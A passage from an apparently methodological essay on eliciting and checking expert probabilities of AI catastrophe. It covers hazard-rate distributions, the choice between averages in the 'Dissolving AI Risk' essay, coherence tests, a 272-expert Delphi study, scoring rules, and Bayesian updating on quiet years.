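The same ambiguity has appeared in research on how well AI agents complete long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of its hour-long tasks should then complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. Later analyses found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on, and Ord, who had suggested the constant rate, concluded that it probably did fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents*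 (2026) objects that this conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, would produce the same pattern. Running the same agent on the same task many times can distinguish the two explanations, but nobody can rerun a century to find out whether AI became safer or had been fairly safe all along.

Still, the effect can only make a rate appear to fall. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecasts imply a rate that rises sixfold and then drops after 2050. Uncertainty about a fixed rate could explain the drop but not the rise, so if the medians are typical of individual experts, those experts expected the danger itself to grow.

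### Different rates matter at different horizons

The economist Martin Weitzman found a closely related result while thinking about climate change. Governments discount future benefits to compare them with present costs. At a constant interest rate r, a dollar in t years is worth exp(−rt) dollars today, which has the same form as the probability of surviving t years at a constant hazard rate. Because nobody knows what interest rates will be in the distant future, Weitzman (1998) argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that one should average exp(−rt) over the possible rates instead of averaging the rates themselves.

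The effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest possible rate. The weight of each candidate rate shrinks exponentially at that rate, so the weight of any higher rate becomes negligible compared with that of the lowest. Weitzman also shows that, if the candidate rates are constant, the effective rate falls at each moment at a speed equal to the variance of the remaining distribution. Expert A's expected rate therefore falls at first by about 0.01 percentage points a year and B's by about 0.1, because B's distribution has ten times the variance. According to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, Britain and France now use discount rates that decline with the horizon.

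Economists have disputed Weitzman's assumption that present values should be averaged, since averaging future values gives the opposite result. That dispute does not apply to hazard rates, because the rules of probability require the probability of surviving T years to be a weighted average of the survival probabilities under each possible rate.

Suppose an expert gives equal probability to yearly rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The mean is 0.37%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the highest rate, so the risk in the coming year depends almost entirely on whether 1% is right. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 90% at the lowest rate, 37% at the middle rate and almost zero at the highest. The expert's overall probability of surviving that long is therefore 42%, and 71% of that comes from the lowest rate. Compounding the mean rate over the same period would give only 2.5%. After a thousand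 years without a catastrophe, the expert would expect a rate of about 0.036% a year.

An elicitor therefore has to ask about different parts of the distribution for different purposes. The probability of very high rates matters most for decisions about the next few years, while the possibility of a rate close to zero matters more for claims about whether humanity will last for many centuries. Most AI policy concerns horizons of a few decades, where high rates still matter most. Rates above 1% a year contribute nearly all of B's mean rate, and even over a century they account for about 73% of B's event probability.

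Weitzman's limit is also approached only over very long time horizons. Applying it to AI would mean assuming that the hazard rate stays constant for centuries, which few people would defend.

### The middle of the distribution is too low

Other people make the opposite mistake and calculate from a typical rate, such as the median. Suppose an expert gives a median of 0.1% a year and a 95th percentile of 1%, and the elicitor fits a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. Here that distance is a factor of ten, or 2.30 in natural logarithms, so the standard deviation σ is 2.30/1.645 = 1.40. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), which is 2.66 here, so the mean rate is about 0.27% a year.

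The event probability has to come from the mean, as Howard showed for single events. For a single year, the probability is close to the mean rate. For longer horizons, it is the mean of the event probabilities that the candidate rates imply. This mean has no simple formula when the distribution over rates is lognormal, but a computer can calculate it numerically.

| Method | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
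|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the median rate as certain | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Treat the mean rate as certain | 0.27% | 2.6% | 23% |
| Average over the whole distribution | 0.26% | 2.5% | 17% |

The median rate gives a probability that is too low at all three horizons, by a factor of more than two and a half for one year. The mean rate gives a probability that is almost right for a decade but too high for a century. The only method that works at all three horizons is to convert each candidate rate into an event probability and then average those probabilities.

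The *geometric mean* of a set of numbers is the exponential of the average of their logarithms. For a lognormal distribution it equals the median, here 0.1%, so it understates the risk just as much.

### An attempt to "dissolve" AI risk

The choice between these averages determined the headline figure of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered prizes to people who could change its mind about AI. The essay put the probability of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at about 1.6%, given that somebody invents human-level AI. The Future Fund's own figure was 15%, and it had said that a figure below 7% would count as a major update.

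The essay starts from Joe Carlsmith's model, which divides the route to catastrophe into six steps. One step is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and another is that an AI system that seeks power could overpower humanity. For the essay, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%, and the average answer to a direct question about the catastrophe was 23.2%.

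The author then borrowed a method from a paper about why nobody has detected alien civilisations. A computer chose one answer at random for each step, usually from six different people, and multiplied them, repeating this 5,000 times. More than half of the products were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product low and no high answer can make up for it. Only 7.6% were above 35%. The author treated the products as the levels of risk in different worlds we might live in, and summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, which came to 1.6% when converted back into a probability.

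Readers objected that 1.6% cannot be the probability of a catastrophe. If there is a 7.6% probability of living in a world where the risk is above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the total probability. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was 9.65%.

A game with two coins shows why the ordinary average is right. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability, and the player wins if both land heads. The probability of winning is either 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, and a person who played many times, with a new pair of coins each time, would win about a quarter of the games. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%. A player who relied on it would turn down a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, although the bet earns $5 on average.

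If the answers to different steps are independent, the ordinary average of their products equals the product of their ordinary averages. For this survey, the product of the averages was 9.74%, practically the same as the simulated 9.65%. Mixing answers at random therefore could not have lowered the event probability, however uncertain each step was. The drop from 9.65% to 1.6% came entirely from the choice of average.

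The answers also weren't really independent, since some people were more worried than others at several steps. The author multiplied each person's six answers together, and the ordinary average of the results was about 17.3%. The geometric mean depended heavily on a few very low answers. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it to about 7%.

The author replied that the geometric mean of the odds seemed a sensible default for combining forecasts, but that he would not insist on it. His main point was that any single number leaves out the distribution, and that people should act differently in a low-risk world than in a high-risk one. He gave the example of someone buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of an electrical fire. A builder then explains that the risk is 50% a year if a certain incompetent electrician did the wiring and 1% if somebody else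 did. The buyer should find out who did the wiring, then replace it if it was the incompetent electrician or stop paying for expensive insurance if it was somebody else.

That part of the reply is right, and it is a good argument for eliciting a distribution. The house example also shows the problem with compounding the average risk. If the average annual risk is 10%, the probability that the bad electrician did the wiring must be about 18%, and the probability of a fire within five years is 22%, not the 41% that compounding would give. But a buyer deciding whether to insure the house for one year, before finding out who did the wiring, needs the ordinary average of 10%. If they used the geometric mean, they would pay far less for insurance than it is worth.

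The essay presented its distribution as a description of the worlds we might live in. On that reading, the probability of a catastrophe is the arithmetic mean. There are some reasons to prefer the geometric mean of the odds when combining forecasts from different people, but that is a separate problem. With the arithmetic mean, the survey supports a figure of about 10% to 17%, although its respondents were 42 volunteers from a community unusually worried about AI.

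### When the model itself may be wrong

The essay's model has another weakness that using a different average can't fix. It describes only one route to catastrophe, and all six steps have to happen. If there is another route, the model's estimate is too low.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the general problem. A report that calculates the probability of a disaster gives only the probability that the disaster happens if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

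P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it does. The probability of the disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

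Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers. Many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because the underlying theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or the arithmetic contains a mistake. Even in hospitals, where mistakes in simple arithmetic can kill patients, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose.

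If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, although a flaw in the report's argument could also mean the true risk is lower. For moderate probabilities, the adjustment could go either way and is usually small. In the paper's example, doubt about the argument might change 10% to 10.001%.

An expert on AI who gives a very low hazard rate therefore has the most reason to worry about this. Suppose the expert has an argument that the rate is one in a million a year, but thinks there is a 2% chance that the argument is flawed and the rate is 0.1% a year. The probability of a catastrophe within a century is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 9.5% if it isn't. Weighting these by 98% and 2% gives 0.2%, twenty times what the argument alone implies. Allowing for the same 2% chance of a flaw would barely change expert A's probability for the coming year, from 0.99%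 to 0.97%.

A second argument can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 2% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.04%. Independent arguments are hard to find for AI, since most arguments for a low risk rely on similar assumptions about how capable future systems will be or how well people will control them.

A 2% chance of a serious flaw also seems optimistic for any present model of AI catastrophe. Sepulveda-Jimenez's three models of civilisational collapse disagreed so widely, even after he fitted them to the same forecasts, that at least one must be badly wrong. If an expert thinks their model has an even chance of being flawed, the probability of a catastrophe given a flawed model gets half the weight in the overall estimate. The expert cannot calculate that probability from the distribution over the rate,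 because the distribution assumes the model is correct, so the elicitor has to ask for it directly.

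## Testing whether an expert's answers agree with one another

Expert A's distribution implies a 9.1% probability of catastrophe within ten years, 33% within fifty and 50% within a hundred. These figures can't contradict one another, because one formula produces all of them. Choosing the gamma distribution's two parameters at random would produce equally coherent figures, so the agreement among A's figures doesn't show whether A's beliefs are coherent.

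To test whether an expert's answers agree with one another, the elicitor has to ask more questions than are needed to fit the distribution. Two percentiles were enough to fit A's curve, which gives a 33% probability of a catastrophe within fifty years. Suppose the elicitor also asks A for that probability directly, before A sees any calculated probabilities, and A says 10%. In de Finetti's betting test, an experimenter could sell A a ticket for 33 cents that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens within fifty years, buy an identical ticket from A for 10 cents, and keep 23 cents whether or not it happens.

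The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. A may have named yearly rates without thinking about how they add up over decades. Or the 10% may be a figure A has repeated for years and never examined. A may also expect the rate to fall, in which case the percentiles describe only the near future and the two answers can be consistent. The elicitor should show A both answers and ask which one they would give up, and why.

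Experts who give event probabilities directly can also contradict themselves, but comparing their answers for several dates may reveal this. If an expert gives only a distribution over the rate, the probabilities calculated from it will agree with one another even if the expert is just as confused. Without the extra questions, the rate method can therefore make an expert look more coherent than they are.

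### Limits on answers for different horizons

An event probability must not fall as the horizon grows, because a catastrophe within ten years is also a catastrophe within twenty. If the expert says that the rate is fixed but unknown, there is also an upper limit. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe within T years. For any candidate rate λ, the probability of getting through T years is x = exp(−λT), and the probability of getting through 2T years is x². The expert doesn't know λ, so their own probabilities are averages over the candidate rates:

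1 − p = E[x]

1 − P(2T) = E[x²]

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, since the difference between them is the variance of x. So E[x²] is at least (1 − p)², and

p ≤ P(2T) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)²

An expert who gives 10% for ten years can consistently give anything from 10% to 19% for twenty. The answer will be 19% only if they are certain of the rate, and close to 10% only if they think the rate is either practically zero or so high that the catastrophe would almost certainly come in the first ten years. These limits hold for every distribution over the rate, so the elicitor can use them without fitting a curve.

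An expert who gives a 10% probability of catastrophe within ten years can give 25% for twenty years without breaking any rule of probability. Together, the answers imply a 16.7% probability of catastrophe in the second decade if there is none in the first, so the average rate rises from about 1.05% a year to 1.8%. The expert may well believe this, for example because they expect more dangerous systems in the second decade, but the elicitor should ask whether they meant it. If they did, they need a rate that changes over time; otherwise, they need to revise one of the two answers. An answer of 20% for twenty years is not worth querying, because people round their answers and 20% is what they get by doubling 10%.

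Asking about a third horizon makes the test much stricter. Suppose the expert gives a 10% probability of a catastrophe within ten years and 15% within twenty, which leaves a 5% probability that the first catastrophe comes in the second decade. If the rate is fixed but unknown, the probability that it comes in the third decade must be at least 2.5%. Years without a catastrophe make high rates less credible, and at lower rates the probability falls more slowly from one decade to the next. Since it fell by half from the first decade to the second, it can fall by at most half again. It also can't exceed 4.7%, because the expected rate never rises while no catastrophe occurs. The answer for thirty years must therefore lie between 17.5% and 19.7%.

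For a horizon k times as long as the first, the upper limit is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to the median forecasts of AI catastrophe from the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel, with horizons counted from the end of 2022 for the tournament and the middle of 2026 for the panel.

| Forecasters | Median for 2030 | Most that a fixed rate allows for 2050 | Median for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
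| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.035% | 0.73% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5.3% | 5% |

The first three groups are well over the limit. Because the limit rises with p, the medians would have stayed within it if the same people had answered both questions and each had stayed within the limit. So at least some members of each group either expected the rate to rise or contradicted themselves. The medians for rapid progress stay within the limit for 2050. That makes some sense, since AI in this scenario is already extremely capable by 2030 and the danger has less room to grow afterwards. But the panel's 10% for 2100 is too low to fit a fixed unknown rate. As with the third decade in the example above, the earlier answers also set a lower limit, and a fixed unknown rate that gives 1% by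 2030 and 5% by 2050 must give at least 12.4% by 2100. An expert who gave all three answers would have to expect the rate to fall at some point, perhaps because of better safeguards. These are group medians, though, so it may be that no expert gave all three.

### Ignoring the horizon

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that people would hardly take the time horizon into account. If they were asked whether a regime will fall within three months, they would weigh the reasons for and against its fall and forget about the three months. The psychologist Barbara Mellers tested this in several studies. In one example, ordinary forecasters gave the Assad regime in Syria a 40% probability of falling within three months and a 41% probability of falling within six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

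Both pairs of answers pass the test for a fixed unknown rate, which allows long-range answers of up to 64% in the first case and 28% in the second. Yet the ordinary forecasters' answers imply that if the regime survived the first three months, its risk of falling in the next three would drop from 40% to under 2%. Someone could believe this if they thought the regime was either about to collapse or almost perfectly safe, but it is much more likely that the forecasters weren't thinking about time. An elicitor should therefore also question long-range answers that barely differ from short-range ones.

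Asking for a rate puts a period of time into the question, which might help, but a person who overlooks "within six months" can also overlook "per year". To check, the elicitor can ask for the expected number of catastrophes per year and, later in the session, per decade. If the rate is constant, the second answer should be ten times the first. An expert who answers 0.01 both times has probably answered a vaguer question about how worrying AI is.

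### Combining several risks

Even people who pay attention to every number have trouble combining them. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked American adults, recruited online, to play the director of an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. Each participant divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks to minimise the probability that any of the disasters would happen. For each risk, they saw the current probability of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that risk would reduce it. The experiments had 2,072 participants in total.

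Humanity has to survive all three risks, so the quantity to maximise is the product of the three survival probabilities. The benefit of raising one of them therefore depends on the proportion by which it increases. If the chances of surviving two disasters are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% while 4% × 80% is 3.2%.

In the first experiment, 783 people passed the attention check and gave usable answers. They allocated more money to risks that money could reduce, as they should, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. A simple model in which people consider the two numbers separately, instead of taking their ratio, matched the average allocations better than the mathematically best strategy (correlations of 0.84 and 0.74). Wordings that emphasised survival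 made little difference.

Surviving ten years also requires surviving each one, so the arithmetic has the same form. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about long-range forecasts. Elga and colleagues gave participants all the probabilities and tested how they spent money, and the three dangers were separate risks faced together, not one danger over many years. The participants also weren't experts on risk. The results do suggest leaving the multiplication to a computer, as the rate method does, but they give no reason to think that people judge yearly rates more accurately than long-range probabilities.

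### The 272 experts and their 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study divided AI risk into 24 domains, such as loss of privacy, false information, and weapons and cyberattacks. For each domain, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

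The experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains, assuming that governments and organisations added no new safeguards against AI risks. A few very worried experts can raise a mean a great deal, and Saeri and colleagues note that the panel disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. The experts also rated only the domains they knew, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters. The 18 figures therefore don't describe any one person's beliefs.

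A probability of 10% over five years corresponds to a constant rate of about 2.1% a year. If the 18 domains were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all of them would be 0.9^18, or 15%, which leaves an 85% probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The actual figures are higher in several domains, including dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). The same calculation gives 93% when it uses the published means for the five domains the panel rated most severe, 10% for the other 13 of the 18, and 5% for the six remaining domains.

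Saeri and colleagues warn that they never asked the panel for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophes in different domains are probably correlated. The domains also overlap. If AI helped somebody make a biological weapon, an attack with it could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Another domain, competitive dynamics, covers companies and states that race one another and release unsafe systems. Any resulting catastrophe would probably belong in some other domain too.

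The 18 rates of 2.1% a year add up to 38% a year, or about 1.9 expected catastrophes in five years. If the domains overlapped so that each catastrophe counted in three of them on average, the expected number of separate catastrophes would be 0.63, and the probability of at least one would be 47%.

Correlation between domains also lowers the total, even if no catastrophe is counted twice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous in general. If it is, each of the 18 domains has a 19% probability of catastrophe, and if not, each has a 1% probability. The average for every domain is still 10%, but the probability of at least one catastrophe is 57%.

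We can't tell from the published means which total is right. If the same people had rated every domain, the probability of at least one catastrophe would have to be at least 21.5%, the figure for the worst domain. The means don't rule out any higher probability, because they add up to more than 100%. Asking each expert for the probability of a catastrophe in at least one domain would have narrowed this range and shown whether their other answers were consistent with it. For example, an expert who gave 20% for weapons and 10% for a catastrophe of any kind would have contradicted themselves.

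The conversion to yearly rates is also doubtful for some domains. A cyberattack happens on a certain date, but inequality and environmental damage build up gradually, and Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm there would be over five years. They had raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from the $10 billion used in a pilot because some AI risks were already causing more damage than that every year. A rate of 2.1% a year reasonably summarizes an opinion about cyberattacks but doesn't mean much for growing inequality.

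Estimates from different panels can also seem inconsistent without contradicting each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a median probability of roughly 16% that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. That event should be more probable than a Delphi catastrophe with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, because nearly any such catastrophe would also meet the Institute's threshold. Yet the Delphi experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. The two estimates would be hard to reconcile if one person held both, but the panels had different members, a median and a mean can differ, and the Delphi experts also counted damage to democracy and privacy.

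### Whether coherent people are more accurate

When an expert's answers conflict, a computer can replace them with the nearest coherent set. Suppose an expert gives a 5% probability to a first catastrophe before 2040, 5% to a first catastrophe between 2040 and 2060, and 16% to any catastrophe before 2060. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by six percentage points. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of the squared changes, moves each answer by two points, to 7%, 7% and 14%.

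This correction always reduces the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, a common measure of accuracy that counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* traces this result to another theorem of de Finetti's. In the example, the total squared error falls by 0.0012 whether the catastrophe comes early, late or not at all. It falls from 0.0306 to 0.0294 if the catastrophe doesn't come, and from 1.6106 to 1.6094 if it comes before 2040. The guaranteed improvement is therefore very small relative to the error when the original answers are far from the truth.

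Coherence would be more useful if it showed which experts were likely to be accurate, but early studies found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, argue that those studies were too small to detect one, and that they let opposite errors cancel out when measuring coherence but not when measuring accuracy.

*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) describes a questionnaire that tests whether people follow the rules of probability, including the rule that an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on the questionnaire forecast more accurately, and their scores explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other personal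 characteristic measured. Similarly, *How generalizable is good judgment* found that superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence.

Collins and colleagues examined how coherence might indicate knowledge. They reanalysed two experiments in which 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, students gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. One group saw related statements one after another, and the other saw them scattered among other topics. The researchers then combined the answers, giving more weight to students whose answers on a topic were more coherent.

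In the best case, this reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with weighting everyone equally. It worked better when the related statements were far apart, because students who are guessing are likely to forget their earlier answers, while those who know that Armstrong was first on the moon will still answer coherently. A student who doesn't know the answer can still be coherent by making the answers add up when the statements come together, or by answering 50% to both a statement and its opposite.

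An elicitor can use this by asking for the fifty-year probability well before or well after the questions about the rate. But it also shows why coherence may be a poor guide to expertise on AI catastrophe. Nobody knows the rate the way people know who walked on the moon. An expert who has memorised a rate and a formula will pass every coherence test, however far apart the questions are, even if the rate is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

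Coherence also didn't carry over well between topics. When Collins and colleagues weighted students' answers on each topic by their coherence on the other 59, accuracy improved only slightly, and hardly at all in the group that saw related statements together. This suggests that an elicitor can't rely on a coherence test about elections or earthquakes to decide whose AI forecasts to weight more heavily. The evidence is mixed, however. Ho and colleagues' questionnaire did predict accuracy across a range of subjects, but their tournaments used questions whose answers became known within a reasonable time.

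Their other data came from a second task, in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two fictional species of turtle from the frequencies of certain genes. Everyone had enough information to calculate the right answer, and giving more weight to people with coherent answers helped because the task required coherent reasoning. Unlike choosing a hazard rate, converting a known rate into an event probability is a task of this kind.

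A forecaster's track record, where one exists, is better evidence of accuracy than any such test. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, followed participants through two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Psychological measures helped predict accuracy at first, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results came in. No such results exist for AI catastrophes, so it is tempting to use coherence as a substitute.

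None of these experiments compares the two ways of asking about a catastrophe. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* comes closest. It compares direct probabilities with probabilities derived from judgements of how much more likely one event is than another. There seems to be no published trial comparing the accuracy of people who gave event probabilities with that of people who gave distributions over the rate of the same events.

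Such a trial would be fairly easy to run on events that happen every few months, such as large internet outages. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to give either hazard rates or event probabilities, and score both groups on the same dates. They would also need to score the event probabilities after a computer had made them coherent. If the hazard rates beat the raw probabilities but not the corrected ones, their advantage would come from the arithmetic that makes answers coherent, and an elicitor could get the same benefit by asking for event probabilities and correcting them afterwards.

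## Checking the distribution against events

An expert's answers can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong, so an elicitor will eventually want to compare the expert's distribution over the rate with what happens. In a given year, a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and the probability the expert assigns to it depends only on the mean of their distribution over that year's chance. The outcome can count for or against the mean but is not evidence about the spread, and waiting longer doesn't solve this problem.

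### Why one outcome can't test the spread

Expert A gives a 0.99% probability of a catastrophe in the coming year and expert B gives 0.95%, although they describe very different states of knowledge. Suppose the elicitor wants to reward whichever expert describes their own uncertainty honestly. Let m be the mean of an expert's distribution over the year's chance of catastrophe. The expert reports some distribution R, honest or not, and later receives a penalty L(R, yes) or L(R, no), depending on what happens. Before the year begins, the expert expects a penalty of

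m × L(R, yes) + (1 − m) × L(R, no)

The expert's real distribution affects this formula only through its mean, m. Two experts with the same mean but different spreads therefore expect the same penalty from any given report, so the same reports are best for both. Since their honest reports would differ, no penalty can make honesty the uniquely best choice for both.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied this problem in machine learning, where researchers had been training systems to predict a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. For ordinary probabilities, a proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. They looked for a rule that would do the same for distributions over probabilities, proved that none exists within two broad classes, and concluded that there seems to be none at all. A rule that ignores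 the report is technically an exception, because an honest report scores as well as any other, but it gives forecasters no incentive to be honest.

The two classes fail in opposite directions. Penalties in the first class push forecasters to claim too much certainty. One natural example averages the squared errors of all the probabilities in the reported distribution. This average equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the distribution, so any spread increases the penalty. B would expect a penalty of 0.0102 for an honest report and 0.0094 for pretending to be certain of the mean. To counteract this, designers of machine-learning systems have added a term that penalizes distributions that are too narrow, which puts the penalty in the second class. But the added term doesn't depend on what the forecaster believes. A and B, whose means are almost equal, would then both minimize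 their expected penalties by reporting practically the same distribution, so at least one of them would have to report dishonestly.

Bengs and colleagues think the cause is that the forecast is about chances, but we observe only outcomes. A direct test would need a sample of chances, which cannot exist if the true chance is a single fixed number. They infer that learning a distribution over chances has to start from a prior, which affects how much uncertainty remains. The spread of an expert's distribution therefore depends partly on the expert's prior.

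Giving a range instead of a distribution causes a similar problem. A weather forecaster might say that the probability of rain is between 50% and 70%. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, cite several proofs that no fixed scoring rule of the usual strict kind rewards an honest range. They get around this with a randomised score based on how the forecast's user might act on the range. The user could act on its average, for instance, or on its worst case. If the user tells the forecaster how likely each of these decision rules is, but not which one will apply, the score can make the honest range the best report.

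This helps only a little for AI catastrophe. Experts give the limits of a range without any probabilities inside it, so a range of 0.01% to 1% a year could fit many different distributions. The score also still depends on an outcome, which for a global catastrophe may come too late for anybody to be rewarded.

### Several outcomes from the same source

Outcomes are more informative when the same source produces more than one. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone will need a cast. Suppose it assigns a probability of 50% to a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is necessary and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell which are which. With one doctor's verdict per scan, half the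 verdicts will be "cast" in either case. The model is therefore well calibrated whichever is true, and the verdicts can't distinguish the two.

A second, independent verdict on each scan shows whether the scans are ambiguous. The two doctors will disagree about half of the scans if they are ambiguous, and about none if each has a clear answer.

Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor *higher-order calibrated* if its predicted distribution of chances matches the real one among all the cases that receive the same prediction. With k independent outcomes per case, one can check a weaker version, which gives good estimates of the first k moments of the distribution (the averages of the chance, its square, and so on up to its kth power). One outcome per case tests only the mean, two also test the variance, and as k grows the check comes closer to testing the full distribution. Howard needed these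 same averages to calculate the probability that several plants all fail.

Suppose A's and B's distributions described how the yearly rate of serious accidents varies among thousands of chemical plants, rather than the rate of a global catastrophe. A and B would both predict an accident at slightly under 1% of the plants in the first year. But A would predict that about 2 plants in 10,000 have accidents in both of the first two years, while B would predict about 9 in 10,000, because B thinks a few plants are very dangerous and most are almost perfectly safe. With enough plants, two years of records would show whose spread was closer to the truth.

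Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because some outcomes, including many health outcomes, occur only once per patient, so a second outcome can't be observed. Extinction is the extreme case, because the world has only one present rate of AI catastrophe and there is no population of similar worlds in which to check whether the rates are spread out as B says.

An elicitor can still check the expert's spread on lesser AI incidents. If the expert gives distributions over the rates of fifty kinds of incident that happen several times a year, a few years of counting will show most of those rates fairly precisely. About 90% of them should lie between the expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. If only half do, the expert's distributions are too narrow, and the same expert's distribution for the catastrophe is probably too narrow as well, although nobody can check by how much.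 *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) similarly suggests that experts' skill at predicting unprecedented events cannot be tested directly, but that their success with nearer and more common events might give some indication of it.

### Updating on events and on quiet years

The rule for updating a gamma distribution, which the questions about imagined quiet years relied on, takes only a few lines to derive. With shape α and rate parameter β, the density of the rate λ is proportional to

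λᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βλ)

If the rate is constant and events occur independently, the probability of exactly k events in t years is

(λt)ᵏ exp(−λt) / k!

Bayes' rule says to multiply the two. Leaving out the factors that don't contain λ, the product is

λᵅ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−(β + t)λ)

This is another gamma density, with α + k in place of α and β + t in place of β. The mean rate changes from α/β to (α + k)/(β + t).

Fitting curves to the experts' percentiles gave Expert A a starting shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 100, and Expert B a shape of 0.1 and a rate parameter of 10. The table shows how their mean rates would change under several possible records. The last column compares how probable each record was under the two distributions. The records with events assume that the catastrophe can still happen again after it occurs.

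| Record | A's mean rate | B's mean rate | Distribution the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 1% | neither |
| 10 quiet years | 0.91% | 0.5% | B, by a factor of 1.03 |
| 100 quiet years | 0.5% | 0.09% | B, by a factor of 1.6 |
| One event in the first year | 2% | 10% | A, by a factor of 1.09 |
| Two events in the first two years | 2.9% | 17.5% | B, by a factor of 4 |

Ten quiet years are a very poor test of whether A or B was right, even though the two react to them differently. A gave the quiet decade a probability of 91% and B gave it 93%, so neither has reason to be surprised, and an onlooker who began with even odds between them would end at 51 to 49 in B's favour. The evidence would favour B by a factor of ten only after more than 1,500 quiet years.

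A single event is not much better at distinguishing A's distribution from B's. It raises B's mean rate tenfold, but A and B considered it about equally improbable beforehand. A second event distinguishes them better because, after the first, B expects many more events than A does. As with the two doctors, the spread affects whether events from the same source tend to occur together. Nobody can plan to learn from a second global catastrophe.

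Quiet years are therefore reliable evidence only against high rates. At a rate of 30% a year, the probability of ten quiet years is only 5%, so an expert who took such a rate seriously should mostly give it up after a quiet decade. Ten quiet years would reduce B's probability of a rate above 10% a year from 2.4% to 0.6%, but B's probability of a rate above 1% a year would fall only from 17% to 12%.

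Those rates above 1% supply most of B's mean, so the mean halves when ten safe years make them less likely. If someone announces in 2036 that ten safe years have halved the risk, the size of that drop will mainly reflect what they believed in 2026. An expert like A could lower their estimate by 9% after the same ten years, and nothing in the record would show that either expert had made a mistake.

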